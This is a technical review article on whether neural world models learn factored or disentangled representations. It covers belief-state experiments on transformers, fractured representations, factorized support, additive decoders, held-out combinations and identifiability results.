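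The main network had four layers, a residual stream of 120 numbers and training sequences of eight tokens. After training, linear regression could recover the correct belief about each process from the residual stream. That alone does not settle the question, because the separate beliefs are also a linear function of the joint belief. The number of dimensions is more informative. A joint belief about these processes varies in 242 dimensions and separate beliefs vary in 10, but some dimensions vary much more than others, so Shai and colleagues counted how many were needed to account for 95% of the variance:

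| Representation | Dimensions for 95% of the variance |
|---|---|
| Joint belief (predicted) | 135 |
| Separate beliefs (predicted) | 10 |
| Network before training | about 100 |
| Network after training | 11 |

A residual stream of 120 numbers is too small for the 135 dimensions of the joint belief, so this network may have had to factor it. But networks with residual streams of 480 numbers, more than enough for the joint belief, gave similar results.

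If the beliefs are fully separate, each should also occupy directions at right angles to the others' directions. Shai and colleagues tested this by varying the symbols of one process while holding the other four fixed. The five processes took up 14 dimensions when counted separately but only 12 together, so their directions still overlapped slightly, though much less than before training.

The separation begins before the first layer, when the transformer replaces each token with a learned vector. The 432 vectors varied in only about 12 dimensions, which is the number needed to represent the symbols separately, since a three-way choice takes two dimensions and a four-way choice takes three. The network had recovered the five symbols behind each arbitrary token number.

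In another experiment, the processes formed a chain, where symbols from earlier processes affected how later ones behaved. The processes were no longer independent, but they were independent given the tokens, because each token reveals the symbols that pass along the chain. The same is true of the Mars rover's weather and battery when the rover can measure the light. The network again used about 10 dimensions.

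### When separate beliefs predict worse

Shai and colleagues then replaced a fraction of the tokens with random ones. This couples the beliefs, because an observer can't tell which tokens are genuine, and a token's five symbols are either all genuine or all random.

A faulty sensor has the same effect. Suppose it reports the gripper's side and the box's side together. Half the time it is right about both, and otherwise it reports one of the four combinations at random. If all four were equally likely beforehand and the sensor reports that both objects are on the left, the joint belief gives that combination a probability of 0.625 and each of the others 0.125. Taken separately, each object is on the left with probability 0.75. If someone then confirms that the gripper is on the left, the sensor was probably working. The probability that the box is also on the left should therefore rise to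 0.83, but a separate belief about the box stays at 0.75.

Shai and colleagues tried noise levels from 0.1% to 50%. At every level, the network's activity collapsed to about 10 dimensions within the first few hundred training steps. With up to 5% noise, it stayed near 10. With 10% or more, it slowly spread into more dimensions as the network's predictions improved, but even at 50% the final number of dimensions was closer to that expected for a factored representation than for a joint one.

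They conclude that transformers have an inductive bias towards factoring, meaning that training tends to find factored solutions even when others would predict better. They call this the Factored World Hypothesis. One possible reason is that separate beliefs provide most of the benefit. In the sensor example, the report gives 0.45 bits of information about the two objects, and separate beliefs keep 0.38 bits. The network would then learn the separate beliefs first and the association later, if at all.

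This makes a trained world model harder to interpret. If its latent state looks factored, the world may factor, or training may have stopped before the model learned the associations between factors. The associations may also be too small to show up in 95% of the variance. If they matter only in rare situations, as for the robot that seldom holds the box, learning them barely lowers the average prediction error, so the model may not learn them. To find out whether the data factor, a researcher has to test the data directly or check whether a model with joint beliefs predicts better.

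A representation can also fall between fully joint and fully factored. For two objects with two sides each, three numbers describe any joint belief: p, q and the strength of the association. A network could keep a separate belief about each object and add a few directions for the associations that matter most. The gradual spread into further dimensions is consistent with this, but the dimension counts do not show what the extra directions represent.

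### Recurrent networks and interacting agents

Many world models, including DreamerV3, use recurrent networks, which update a fixed-size memory at each step instead of looking back over the whole sequence. Shai and colleagues found the same tendency in these networks, but it was weaker. A simple recurrent network with a memory of 32 numbers used about 10 dimensions, while one with 64 numbers used about 16. LSTMs, a more elaborate recurrent design, used more dimensions even at the smaller size. A simple recurrent network with 256 numbers, enough to represent the joint belief, was still closer to the factored prediction.

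Learning seems to matter as well as architecture. *Factorization Regret mediates compositional generalization in latent space* (2026) compares a fully trained recurrent network with one in which only the connections into and out of the memory were trained. Both networks represented beliefs about different variables separately after one observation, but only the fully trained network still did so by the end of the sequence.

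Ehrlich and colleagues extended the transformer experiments to agents that respond to each other. They trained a network on the actions of two simulated agents, then replaced its belief about one agent with the belief from a different sequence and left the other unchanged. The predictions moved about 98% of the way to the correct ones for the new pair of beliefs. This shows that the network uses the separate beliefs, which regression alone can't show. However, the replacement did not work well for every process they tried. In a version with five agents, a joint belief would have needed 124 dimensions to explain 95% of the variance, about 11 times as many as the network used.

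When Ehrlich and colleagues hid one agent's actions, an ideal predictor needed about 22 dimensions instead of 8, because a hidden signal couples the beliefs on either side of it. As predicted, the trained networks also used more dimensions, 27 on average instead of 16, and the number rose in all ten comparisons. But with everything visible, the networks used twice as many dimensions as they needed. Ehrlich and colleagues also caution that counting dimensions by variance can miss features that a network stores in overlapping directions.

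All these networks are small, and their data come from artificial processes for which the researchers could calculate the correct beliefs. Shai and colleagues mainly used sequences of only eight tokens, though sequences of 33 and 101 gave similar results. In their data, the belief about each process also corresponds exactly to the probabilities of its next symbol, so the experiments can't distinguish a network that tracks hidden states from one that only tracks next-symbol probabilities. A planner needs to predict further ahead than the next symbol.

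### The case that trained networks are fractured

Kumar, Clune and colleagues give a less encouraging picture in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025). They propose that conventional training tends to produce "fractured entangled representations". A representation is fractured if it stores one concept in several disconnected pieces, such as one way of adding for pencils and another for chickens. It is entangled if things that should be independent interfere with each other. The opposite is a unified factored representation, in which each regularity appears once and independent factors stay separate. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) notes that this ideal resembles disentanglement but concerns the representations inside a network, whereas disentanglement research mostly concerns the latent code of a generative model.

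The main evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked. A small network drew each picture by converting each pixel's position into a colour, and an algorithm varied the networks behind the chosen pictures. One line of descent led to a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues took the skull network's architecture, gave it random weights and trained it to draw the same skull using gradient descent, the standard training method. The two pictures are practically identical.

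Since the input is only a pixel's position, one can display everything a neuron does as an image. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists. In the trained network, the 12 layers before the output contain irregular patches, and symmetry appears only in the finished picture. Changing a single weight in the evolved network can make the skull open its mouth or wink, while changing one in the trained network distorts the picture. Two other Picbreeder images gave similar results.

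Neither network has lost any information about the skull, but they respond differently to being modified. Kumar and colleagues expect this difference to affect how well a network generalizes and learns new things.

Examining neurons one at a time might miss factored structure. The separate beliefs in Shai and colleagues' transformers, for example, occupy directions that combine many neurons, so those networks might also look disorganized neuron by neuron. To address this, Kumar and colleagues used principal component analysis to examine other directions, and they changed many weights at once in random directions. The trained network still looked disorganized, and the evolved one did not.

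Differences in training data may partly explain why the two sets of results differ. The five processes occurred in many different combinations, so the data showed that they vary separately. A single picture of a skull doesn't show the mouth opening while the eyes stay the same, so nothing in it makes the mouth a separate factor. But the symmetry was visible in the picture, and the trained network still did not use it in its inner layers. Kumar and colleagues accept that training on many skulls might produce a unified representation. They also report that evolution aimed at a fixed target picture gives bloated networks, so the fixed target may matter more than gradient descent.

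A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026), suggests that gradient descent can do better with an added penalty. The researchers trained a second network to compress the activity of the first, and penalized the first when its activity was hard to compress. A network trained this way to draw a butterfly had visibly more regular inner patterns. The same penalty helped a transformer learn division modulo 97. Together with weight decay, a standard technique that keeps weights small, it cut the typical number of training steps the transformer needed to solve new problems by a factor of about 12. That count leaves out the work of training the second network. Faster generalization also doesn't show that the transformer separated independent factors.

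### Tests on larger language models

Shai and colleagues argue that large models should be under even more pressure to factor, because no residual stream could hold a joint belief about everything that matters in a text. This shows that a large model has to compress its beliefs, but the associations it drops may still be important.

Kumar and colleagues first look for fracture in language models' answers. GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but not chickens, ducks and geese, while GPT-4 could do both. They argue that GPT-4's success doesn't prove it has a single procedure for adding, since the network trained to draw the skull also produces a perfect image despite its fractured internals. That is fair, but it means correct answers can't count against the hypothesis, so a real test has to look inside the model. Kumar and colleagues cite several studies that do. One found that language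 models often do arithmetic with many rules of thumb, some of which apply only within a certain range, instead of one general method. Another found that a network trained on moves in the board game Othello relied on many rules that each fit only particular squares.

Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, report that when a concept appears in training data in several forms, such as the same fact in English and in Swahili, a model can keep these forms apart instead of storing one shared concept. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) measures such separation for individual facts by masking part of a model to target one fact in one task, such as a country's capital in a multiple-choice question, and testing how much the model's performance changes for other pairs of facts and tasks.

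In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) found belief states in six open language models, the largest with 9 billion parameters. They prompted the models with sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 artificial processes with hidden states, most of which they designed for the study. Linear regression recovered the correct beliefs with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99, and when the researchers replaced a belief, the model's predictions changed to match. For two of the four families of processes, the models' activity contained more information about the hidden state than the next-letter probabilities could explain, which partly answers the doubt about Shai and colleagues' data. But each sequence came from a single process, so there was nothing to factor, and they leave factored processes to future work.

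*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) used text closer to ordinary language. Jerpelea had a language model write text while steering it towards one of eight unrelated features. The features were arranged in a ring, and each switch went to a neighbouring feature. A transformer with 110 million parameters then learned from this text alone. Its activity predicted an ideal observer's belief about the current feature with an R² of 0.49. A control model, trained on text that switched between the same features at random, reached 0.41. Most of the score therefore reflects recognizing the features, and only the difference of 0.08 reflects knowing how they change. The two models did equally well on text before the first switch, where knowledge of the ring can't help, which supports this reading.

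None of these studies measures how many dimensions a large language model uses to represent several hidden factors at once. Jerpelea suggests planting several variables in the same text. If some of them were independent given the text and others were not, the test would repeat the noisy-token experiment in something close to natural language.

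## Should a split model allow combinations it has never seen?

Splitting a learned world model into factors can produce combinations that were absent from its training data. A database engineer would count these as errors, but in a world model some may be correct generalizations. For example, a model trained on pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand should allow a cow on sand. But a model that has seen a gripper hold a box on the left and on the right should not allow the gripper to be on the left while the box it holds is on the right.

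The database rule works because the engineer treats the table as complete, whereas training data are only a sample. Twenty factors with 10 values each have 10²⁰ possible combinations, so any data set lacks nearly all of them.

### Telling rare combinations from impossible ones

Suppose one animal photograph in 20,000 shows a cow on sand, and a data set has 10,000 photographs. The chance that it contains no cow on sand is 61%. If cows on sand were impossible, the chance would be 100%. Their absence therefore favours "impossible" over "rare" by a factor of only about 1.6. More photographs would settle this case, but there are always rarer combinations. *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) points out that two models can agree on everything in the training data and still disagree about new combinations.

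The answer has to come from outside the training data. An engineer may know a physical rule, such as that a held box is always where the gripper is, and can use it to decide what to put in the shared part. For the held box, that is the grasp location.

A robot can also try to produce the combination. One success proves that it is possible, but 300 independent failed attempts show only, with 95% confidence, that an attempt succeeds less than 1% of the time.

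The remaining option is to make an assumption about the decoder, the network that turns latent states back into images. If its form is restricted enough, the images it has learned determine the images of new combinations. But this establishes only what a new combination would look like, not whether it can happen, since a decoder can produce a clear image of something impossible.

### Factorized support

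The support of a distribution is the set of combinations that have probability above zero. It is factorized if every combination of individually possible values is itself possible:

supp(Z₁, …, Z_k) = supp(Z₁) × … × supp(Z_k).

Factorized support is the condition for splitting a table into its separate columns with an empty shared part. It is weaker than statistical independence. For example, the free gripper that hovers near the box has factorized support even though its position is correlated with the box's.

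*Desiderata for Representation Learning* (Wang and Jordan, 2021) derives the condition from a causal definition of disentanglement, in which the factors do not affect one another but a hidden common cause may influence them all. In the animal pictures, for example, climate could affect both the species and the background. Wang and Jordan also assume positivity, which means that no value of the common cause rules out any value of a factor. Given the climate, the factors are independent and each possible value has positive probability, so every combination of these values does too. The support is therefore factorized, even if the factors are strongly correlated.

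In database terms, the common cause is a shared part. If positivity holds, meaning that no value of the common cause rules out any value of a factor, then dropping the common cause creates no spurious combinations. The grasp place violates positivity because a grasp on the left rules out a gripper on the right.

A missing combination can therefore mean that the factors affect each other, that a common cause rules the combination out, or that the sample is too small. Wang and Jordan assume, for example, that rabbits can't swim, so a picture of a rabbit can't have the sea as its background. They count the animal and the background as entangled, but many people would still want a model to store them separately. The held box raises the same difficulty.

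### Training a model to have factorized support

Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support*, reached the same condition independently, by looking for a weaker assumption than independence. They turned it into a training loss, Hausdorff Factorized Support (HFS). Let S be the set of latent states that the encoder produces and S× the set of all recombinations of their coordinates. For each recombination, find the distance to the nearest real latent state. The Hausdorff distance is the largest of these:

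d_H = max over z in S× of ( min over z′ in S of ‖z − z′‖ ).

If the support is factorized, every recombination is already a real latent state, so the distance is zero. If a gripper never lets go of the box and both positions range from 0 to 1, the real states lie on the diagonal of a square. The worst recombination puts the gripper at 0 and the box at 1. The nearest real state has both at ½, so the distance is 0.71.

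d_H measures how far impossible states are from possible ones, not how many there are. Suppose two boxes, each 0.05 wide, slide along the same shelf and cannot overlap. A recombination that puts both at the same point is impossible, but moving them slightly apart makes it possible, so d_H is only about 0.035. A loss based on d_H would therefore barely penalize a model for ignoring the rule that solid objects can't occupy the same place.

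HFS applies the distance to two latent variables at a time and adds up the results. Roth and colleagues argue that requiring every combination of many factors to be possible may be too strong, and that no realistic data set could show them all. Using full recombinations would also take too much computation, since a batch of 64 images with ten latent variables has about 10¹⁸ of them, but only 184,320 pairwise ones. Training also includes a loss for reconstructing the image, because otherwise the encoder could collapse and make the distance zero.

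Roth and colleagues trained more than 20,000 models on three sets of images with known factors. They measured disentanglement with a score that is high when each latent variable helps to predict only one true factor. The table gives median scores out of 100 on uncorrelated test images, first for β-VAE, a standard method that pushes latent variables towards independence, and then for β-VAE with HFS added:

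| Factors in the training data | Shapes3D | dSprites | MPI3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| uncorrelated | 70.7 → 91.2 | 32.2 → 49.9 | 25.6 → 32.8 |
| one correlated pair | 71.6 → 80.9 | 9.5 → 19.7 | 20.5 → 28.4 |
| one factor correlated with all others | 38.0 → 63.5 | 11.4 → 15.8 | 11.8 → 16.1 |

The reported gain from HFS over standard methods is up to 61%. HFS also helped classifiers trained to read the true factors from the latent variables when the correlations differed between training and testing. That improvement was up to 28%, mostly when the difference was large. HFS improves the scores consistently, but most of them remain low when the correlations are strong.

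One reason may be that HFS penalizes an empty region whether the missing combination is impossible or just absent from the data. If the training images contain no cow on sand, a correct encoder leaves the region for that combination empty, and HFS penalizes the encoder for it. In the runs with one correlated pair, the correlation formula makes combinations from opposite ends of the two ranges about 5 × 10²¹ times rarer than matching ones, so no training set will contain them even though they are possible in principle.

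### What a pairwise test misses

In the parity table, every row has an even number of ones. Each pair of bits still takes all four combinations, so HFS is zero. But each missing triple differs from the nearest row in the table by one bit, so the full Hausdorff distance is 1.

The original gripper table also passes, although a gripper on the left never holds a box on the right. HFS therefore counts unseen pairs as a fault in the representation but does not check for unseen triples.

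Roth and colleagues' criterion has no shared part, so it cannot describe two variables that combine freely in some situations but not in others. A version with a shared part would fit the gripper better. It would require factorized support separately for each grasp place, which is the same condition as the multivalued dependency.

### When the decoder determines the missing image

Suppose a robot has photographed its gripper and box in three of the four arrangements, and the one with both on the right is missing. If each image is the sum of a gripper image and a box image, the three photographs determine the fourth, pixel by pixel:

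image(right, right) = image(right, left) + image(left, right) − image(left, left),

where the gripper's side comes first. Without the assumption about sums, any fourth image would be consistent with the other three.

Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, proved a version of this for a learner that sees only images and must find the positions itself. A decoder is additive if it has the form

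f(z) = Σ f_B(z_B),

where each block z_B describes one object. The theorem assumes that the true and learned decoders are both additive and that the learned model reconstructs the training images perfectly. It also needs some technical conditions, including that the true decoder is sufficiently nonlinear and that the training scenes form one connected region.

Under these assumptions, each learned block decoder produces the same image as one of the true block decoders, apart from a constant and a relabelling of the object's positions. Each match involves only one object, so it holds wherever the other objects are. The constants cancel when the blocks are added, so the learned decoder is correct for every combination of block values seen in training, even if those values never appeared together. Lachapelle and colleagues call this Cartesian-product extrapolation.

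In one test, the training images showed two balls that move up and down, but never both in the upper half. An additive decoder could draw the missing images, but an ordinary one could not. On images from the missing region, the additive model's latent variables matched the balls' true heights with an average score of 89.5 out of 100, compared with 73.7 for the ordinary model. This was the right generalization because both balls can be high at once.

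Lachapelle and colleagues show that the same theorem can lead to an impossible scene. If the training data include two balls at positions (1, 2) and (2, 1), the recombinations include (1, 1) and (2, 2), where both balls occupy the same place. The theorem guarantees sensible images only if we also assume that all recombinations are possible, which the training images can't confirm.

The theorem also excludes scenes where one object hides part of another, since a sum of separate images can't remove the hidden pixels. And it doesn't apply if the gripper always holds the box the same way, because the pairs of gripper and box positions then lie on a line. The theorem requires training scenes that fill a region where each position can vary separately.

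### Experiments with held-out combinations

Additivity suits separate objects, but not the properties of a single object. For example, an image of a square on the right is not the sum of an image of "square" and an image of "right". Ordinary disentangled models don't assume additivity, and it was an open question whether they would generalize without it.

In *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation* (2021), Montero, Ludwig and colleagues tested whether models could handle new combinations by removing some from the training data. In dSprites, each image shows a shape with a certain size, rotation, and horizontal and vertical position. Dividing each of these five factors into three ranges gives 243 combinations. When the researchers removed one combination (certain ellipses in the bottom right corner), every model could still reconstruct the missing images. But when they removed all squares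 from the right half, the models failed to reconstruct them, even though the models had seen squares on the left and other shapes on the right.

More disentangled models did no better. Entangled ones tended to draw a blob in the correct place, while disentangled ones drew the most similar shape they had seen there. Even a decoder that received the true factors as input failed to draw the missing squares. The models probably succeeded in the easy test by interpolating between similar images, so a test that leaves out only a few isolated combinations is a poor measure of recombination.

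In *Lost in Latent Space*, Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022) then looked at the encoder. They trained models on a task that strongly encouraged disentanglement and selected ones that typically scored above 0.95 out of 1 for it. On dSprites and a set of coloured 3D shapes, the encoders put unseen combinations in the same places in latent space as familiar ones. For example, a square on the right was encoded as another shape, such as an ellipse, on the right. With images of a robot arm, the shift was smaller and the positions in latent space became more variable.

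These models had separate latent variables for shape and position, but in effect they ruled out combinations missing from the training data. Their latent space contained a place for a square on the right, but the encoder did not use it. So showing that a world model is disentangled on its training data does not establish how it will handle new combinations. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) summarizes later work by the same group, which found that highly disentangled models still fail when factors interact. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) describes the relationship between disentanglement and generalization as still under debate.

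### World models with new goals

A world model must also predict what actions do in new combinations of circumstances. Nam and colleagues' benchmark, AnyGoal, tests this with eight variants of four standard tasks. The training data includes each position and action in a variant, but rarely in the same combinations. In Push-T, for example, an expert pushes a T-shaped block to a target. In the variant Avoid-T, the agent has to move around without touching the block. A model trained on Push-T performs poorly on this variant, even though its training data includes all the required movements.

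The expert's habits partly explain why. When the pusher is far from the block, the expert nearly always moves towards it, so a model can predict the next position without using the action. Nam and colleagues tested for this shortcut by replacing the recorded action with others and measuring how much the prediction changed. It changed less where the expert's behaviour varied least. This suggests that the models partly relied on the expert's habits, though it doesn't prove that their predictions were wrong.

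Nam and colleagues also trained models on the true positions instead of images, to separate perception errors from prediction errors. On variants without contact, these models planned at least as well as on the original tasks. On variants with contact, they consistently did worse, and their prediction errors often grew by a factor of 10 to 1,000. The variables were already separate and correct, so the failure came from how the models predicted interactions. Models trained on images sometimes failed where those trained on true positions succeeded, which suggests encoder errors like those Montero and colleagues found.

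Nam and colleagues give a condition under which a model can handle new combinations. Suppose that, within one type of interaction such as free movement, each variable's next value depends on only a few inputs. If the training data cover every relevant combination of those inputs, and the model has learned each dependence correctly, it can predict the next state even when the complete combination is new.

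Suppose the gripper and the box each have 100 positions and there are four commands, which makes 40,000 combinations. When the gripper isn't pushing the box, its next position depends only on its current position and the command (400 cases), and the box's next position depends only on its current position (100 cases). A log can cover all of these cases while missing most of the 40,000 combinations. When the gripper pushes the box, the box's next position also depends on the gripper's position and the command, so the log has to include many more combinations. Someone still has to work out which inputs matter, and Nam and colleagues regard learning this from recorded data as an open problem.

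There is less evidence about new combinations of objects. *Relational Structural Causal Models* (2026) notes that researchers have seldom tested object-based world models on them. For new combinations of actions, *UniAction* (2026) presents a video model that can combine controls such as hand and camera movements, although each training example contained only one form of control. Its evidence is three long videos, which show that such combinations can work but not how reliably.

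Testing a model on real episodes can show that it fails on possible combinations, but real episodes contain no impossible ones. Impossible combinations appear in the model's own predictions. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) trained a model on 200 simulated control tasks and found such errors mostly where training data were sparse. In Pong, a ball that had just scored could jump back into play. Given an unfamiliar maze, the model could keep the agent and the goal in the right places but draw the walls of a maze from its training data. Montero and colleagues' models similarly replaced an unfamiliar square with a familiar shape.

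Hansen and Wang used signs of uncertainty, such as how much the model's predictions vary when it starts from different random noise, to decide what data to collect next. The system imagines several courses of action, carries out the one with the most uncertain predictions, and trains on the result. It adapted to environments it had never seen with as few as 50 real trajectories. The simulator, not the model, thus determines which of the imagined events can happen. Trying doubtful combinations on a real robot would take longer and could break something, so known physical rules are worth building in.

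## Does a lossless split show that the model found the real factors?

No, because the same states can have several lossless splits, most of which do not use the real factors. Take two independent fair bits, the gripper's side, A, and the box's side, E, with 0 for left and 1 for right. Let D be their XOR, which records whether the two are on the same side:

| Gripper A | Box E | D = A XOR E |
|---|---|---|
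| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Any two of these columns determine the third. Any two are also independent, because each of their four combinations has probability ¼. A model could store the state as (A, E), (A, D) or (E, D), and each would be an exact split with an empty shared part.

These are the only three splits. There are 24 ways to give four states different two-bit codes, and each split accounts for eight of them, because swapping the two bits or exchanging 0 and 1 within a bit leaves the split unchanged. The same count for three fair bits gives 8!/48 = 840 splits.

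Unequal probabilities can remove the ambiguity for discrete variables, but not for continuous ones. If the gripper is on the right 70% of the time and the box 60% of the time, (A, E) is the only pair that is still independent.

### Continuous factors

Let z₁ and z₂ be independent standard Gaussians. Their joint density depends only on the distance from the origin, so rotating the plane does not change it. A rotation by 45° gives

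u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and v = (z₁ − z₂)/√2,

which are again independent standard Gaussians and determine z₁ and z₂. Every other angle gives another such pair. Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (2026), in *DSReg*, describe what this does to a household robot that has to slide a cup while a knife stays where it is. If one latent variable mixes the two positions, changing it to move the cup also moves the knife.

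If the mixing is linear and at most one factor is Gaussian, independent component analysis (ICA), the standard method for separating mixed signals, recovers the factors except for their order and scale. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2022) restates this result and explains why it fails when the mixing is nonlinear, as it is in camera images.

Suppose the positions of the gripper and the box are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. We can convert each to the value at the same percentile of a standard Gaussian, rotate the pair by 45°, and convert back. Positions of 0.84 and 0.5 become 1 and 0, then 0.71 and 0.71, and finally 0.76 and 0.76. The new coordinates are also independent and uniform, and every step is reversible, but each coordinate depends on both positions.

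Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that independent parts exist even when the original variables depend on each other. *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (2019) reviews their construction, which *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) traces to Darmois in 1952. For two continuous variables, x₁ and x₂, the construction replaces x₂ with its percentile among the cases that have the same x₁. This percentile is uniform between 0 and 1 whatever x₁ is, so it is independent of x₁, and x₁ and the percentile together determine x₂.

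If a box always stays within a few centimetres of a gripper, the construction gives the gripper's position and an independent number for the box, or, if we start from the box, the box's position and an independent number for the gripper. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls the consequence absurd, because independence alone would let us count any observed variable as a real component, even the brightness of one pixel. In database terms, if we can compute new columns, we can split any distribution with a density exactly into parts that share nothing, so the existence of such a split is no evidence about the world.

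### The impossibility theorem and its test

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that any two or more independent latent variables with a density can be reversibly recoded in infinitely many ways that keep the same distribution but make every new variable depend on every old one. A generator that starts from the recoded variables can produce the same images with the same probabilities. A method that uses only images cannot distinguish the two generators, so the factors it finds must be entangled with respect to at least one of them.

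The theorem covers arbitrary generators, and Locatello and colleagues accept that real images may have structure that a suitable method can exploit. To test whether existing methods exploit it, they trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of images, using six methods, each with six regularization strengths and 50 random seeds. All six methods are variational autoencoders, which compress each image into a few noisy latent variables, with extra loss terms meant to encourage disentanglement. They evaluated the models with six metrics that compare the latent variables with the true factors.

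The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and regularization strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. Runs with bad settings often beat runs with good ones because of a lucky seed. It would also be hard to identify the lucky runs without knowing the true factors, because reconstruction error and other measures that don't need labels had no consistent relationship with the scores.

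Locatello and colleagues then tried choosing settings on images for which the true factors are available and using them elsewhere. They counted how often the resulting model did at least as well as one picked at random:

| Settings chosen with | Did at least as well as a random model |
|---|---|
| same score, same images | 80.7% |
| different score, same images | 62.6% |
| same score, different images | 59.3% |
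| different score, different images | 54.9% |

The last figure is barely better than a coin toss. The methods also did not reliably make the latent variables independent. Stronger regularization generally made the noisy latent variables less correlated, but for most methods it made their means, which researchers normally use as the representation, more correlated. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), the longer journal version, adds that different scores do not always identify the same models as disentangled.

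The experiments used one network architecture and simple images with no order in time, so they are weak evidence about models trained on video and actions. Locatello and colleagues recommend studying interaction and temporal structure.

### What actions and time add

Suppose a button moves the gripper to the other side and has no effect on the box. From time to time, a person moves the box to the other side. Each event changes some of the stored variables:

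| Stored pair | Pressing the button changes | Moving the box changes |
|---|---|---|
| A, E | A | E |
| A, D | A and D | D |
| D, E | D | D and E |

If nobody ever moves the box, only the middle column matters. It rules out (A, D) if we want one part that the button controls and one that it does not. It does not rule out (D, E), because a robot that has never seen the box move cannot tell "the gripper's side" from "whether the gripper is on the box's side".

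Now suppose the person moves the box with probability 0.1 at each step, whatever the robot does. In (D, E), both variables change whenever the box moves, so their next values share 0.47 bits of information even given the current state and the action. Predicting them separately would lose that information. In (A, D), the next values are independent given the state and the action, but the button affects both. Only (A, E) has both an exogenous part and a separate rule for how each part changes.

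The log must include the button presses. If the robot tosses a fair coin to decide whether to press and the log omits the result, D changes half the time whether or not the box has moved. The pair (D, E) then behaves exactly like (A, E), and no amount of data can distinguish them.

### Four blocks of latent variables

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning World Models with Identifiable Factorization*, combine such evidence from actions with evidence from rewards. Their world model, IFactor, has one block of latent variables for each of the four types of information that CausalDreamer also distinguishes. Their examples come from driving:

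| Last action affects it directly | Influences present or future reward | Example |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | the car's speed and position |
| no | yes | other vehicles, weather |
| yes | no | music in the car |
| no | no | distant scenery |

A variable is controllable if the last action gives information about it beyond what the previous state gives. A variable is reward-relevant if it gives information about the total future reward beyond what the recent actions and the previous reward-relevant variables give. These tests find the right blocks only if every causal influence produces a statistical dependence, as Liu and colleagues assume.

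"Controllable" here means controllable within one step. Other drivers brake when the car cuts in, so they are not exogenous in Dietterich and colleagues' sense, but they belong in the second block because they react later. Similarly, when a cart balances a pole, a push moves the cart at once and the pole one step later. When Liu and colleagues trained IFactor on images of this system, it put the cart's position in the first block and the pole's angle in the second.

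The four blocks change independently given the previous state and the action, which is the condition (D, E) violated. They may influence each other from one step to the next, except that the reward-irrelevant blocks cannot influence the relevant ones.

Identifiability is the guarantee that data and stated assumptions fix the latent factors, up to named ambiguities. Liu and colleagues proved it block by block: each learned block is a reversible function of the corresponding true block. Besides the structure just described, the theorem needs two assumptions:

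1. A smooth, reversible function turns the latent variables, together with noise in the reward, into the current image and the total future reward. Pong would normally fail this with single frames as observations, since they omit the ball's direction.
2. The effect of the latent variables on the image and the reward varies enough from state to state. A linear function fails this, because its effects are the same everywhere.

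Liu and colleagues predicted each learned block from the corresponding true block, and vice versa, on synthetic data built to meet the theorem's conditions. The average R² was 0.98 in both directions, while R² between blocks that should not match was at most 0.25. This confirms that training can find the solution the theorem describes, but not that real scenes meet the conditions.

In a test with a simulated robot desk, the robot had to turn a television screen green by pressing a button, yet IFactor put the screen's greenness among the reward-irrelevant variables. Liu and colleagues explain that the colour adds no information about the reward beyond what the arm and the button provide. The split was useful for the task, since a policy trained on the two reward-relevant blocks did better than policies trained on other combinations. But most people would name the screen's colour as one of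 the factors that matter in this task.

The theorem assumes that no factor affects another within a single time step. A gripper carrying a box violates this assumption because the box moves in the same frame as the gripper, and so does any process that runs faster than the camera's frame rate.

### Recovering individual variables

Block-wise identifiability doesn't guarantee that the model separates the variables inside a block. If a second button moved the box and both sides mattered for the reward, A and E would be in the same block, and the theorem would allow the model to store (A, D) there instead of (A, E). *Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Causality-Guided Self-Adaptive Representations* (2024) proves that each variable can be recovered separately, under the stronger assumption that all the variables, not just the blocks, change independently given the previous state,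 plus a technical condition on their dynamics. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) instead assumes that the network learns many tasks at once and is biased toward simple functions.

*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* proves that if the true variables are independent Gaussians that drift at the same rate, LeJEPA's best code is the true state up to a rotation or reflection. LeJEPA trains an encoder to give successive observations similar codes, while SIGReg keeps the overall distribution of the codes Gaussian. Suppose each variable has a correlation of 0.9 from one observation to the next. A linear function of the state keeps this correlation, but purely quadratic and cubic features have correlations of only 0.9² = 0.81 and 0.9³ = 0.73. Any nonlinear distortion therefore makes successive codes less similar, so training removes it.

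A rotation preserves distances, so it doesn't harm a planner that only measures the distance to a goal. It does matter for a planner that adjusts one variable at a time, like the robot with the cup and the knife.

No test of the latent distribution can detect the rotation, so Zheng and colleagues look at how the latent variables affect the observations. Suppose the gripper's position affects 300 pixels and the box's position affects 200 others, for a total of 500 dependencies. After a rotation that mixes the two positions, each latent variable affects all 500 pixels, and the total rises to 1,000. Their method, DSReg, takes a code that is already correct up to a rotation and searches for the rotation with the fewest dependencies. In practice, it minimizes the total size of the dependencies, which is easier to optimize than their number.

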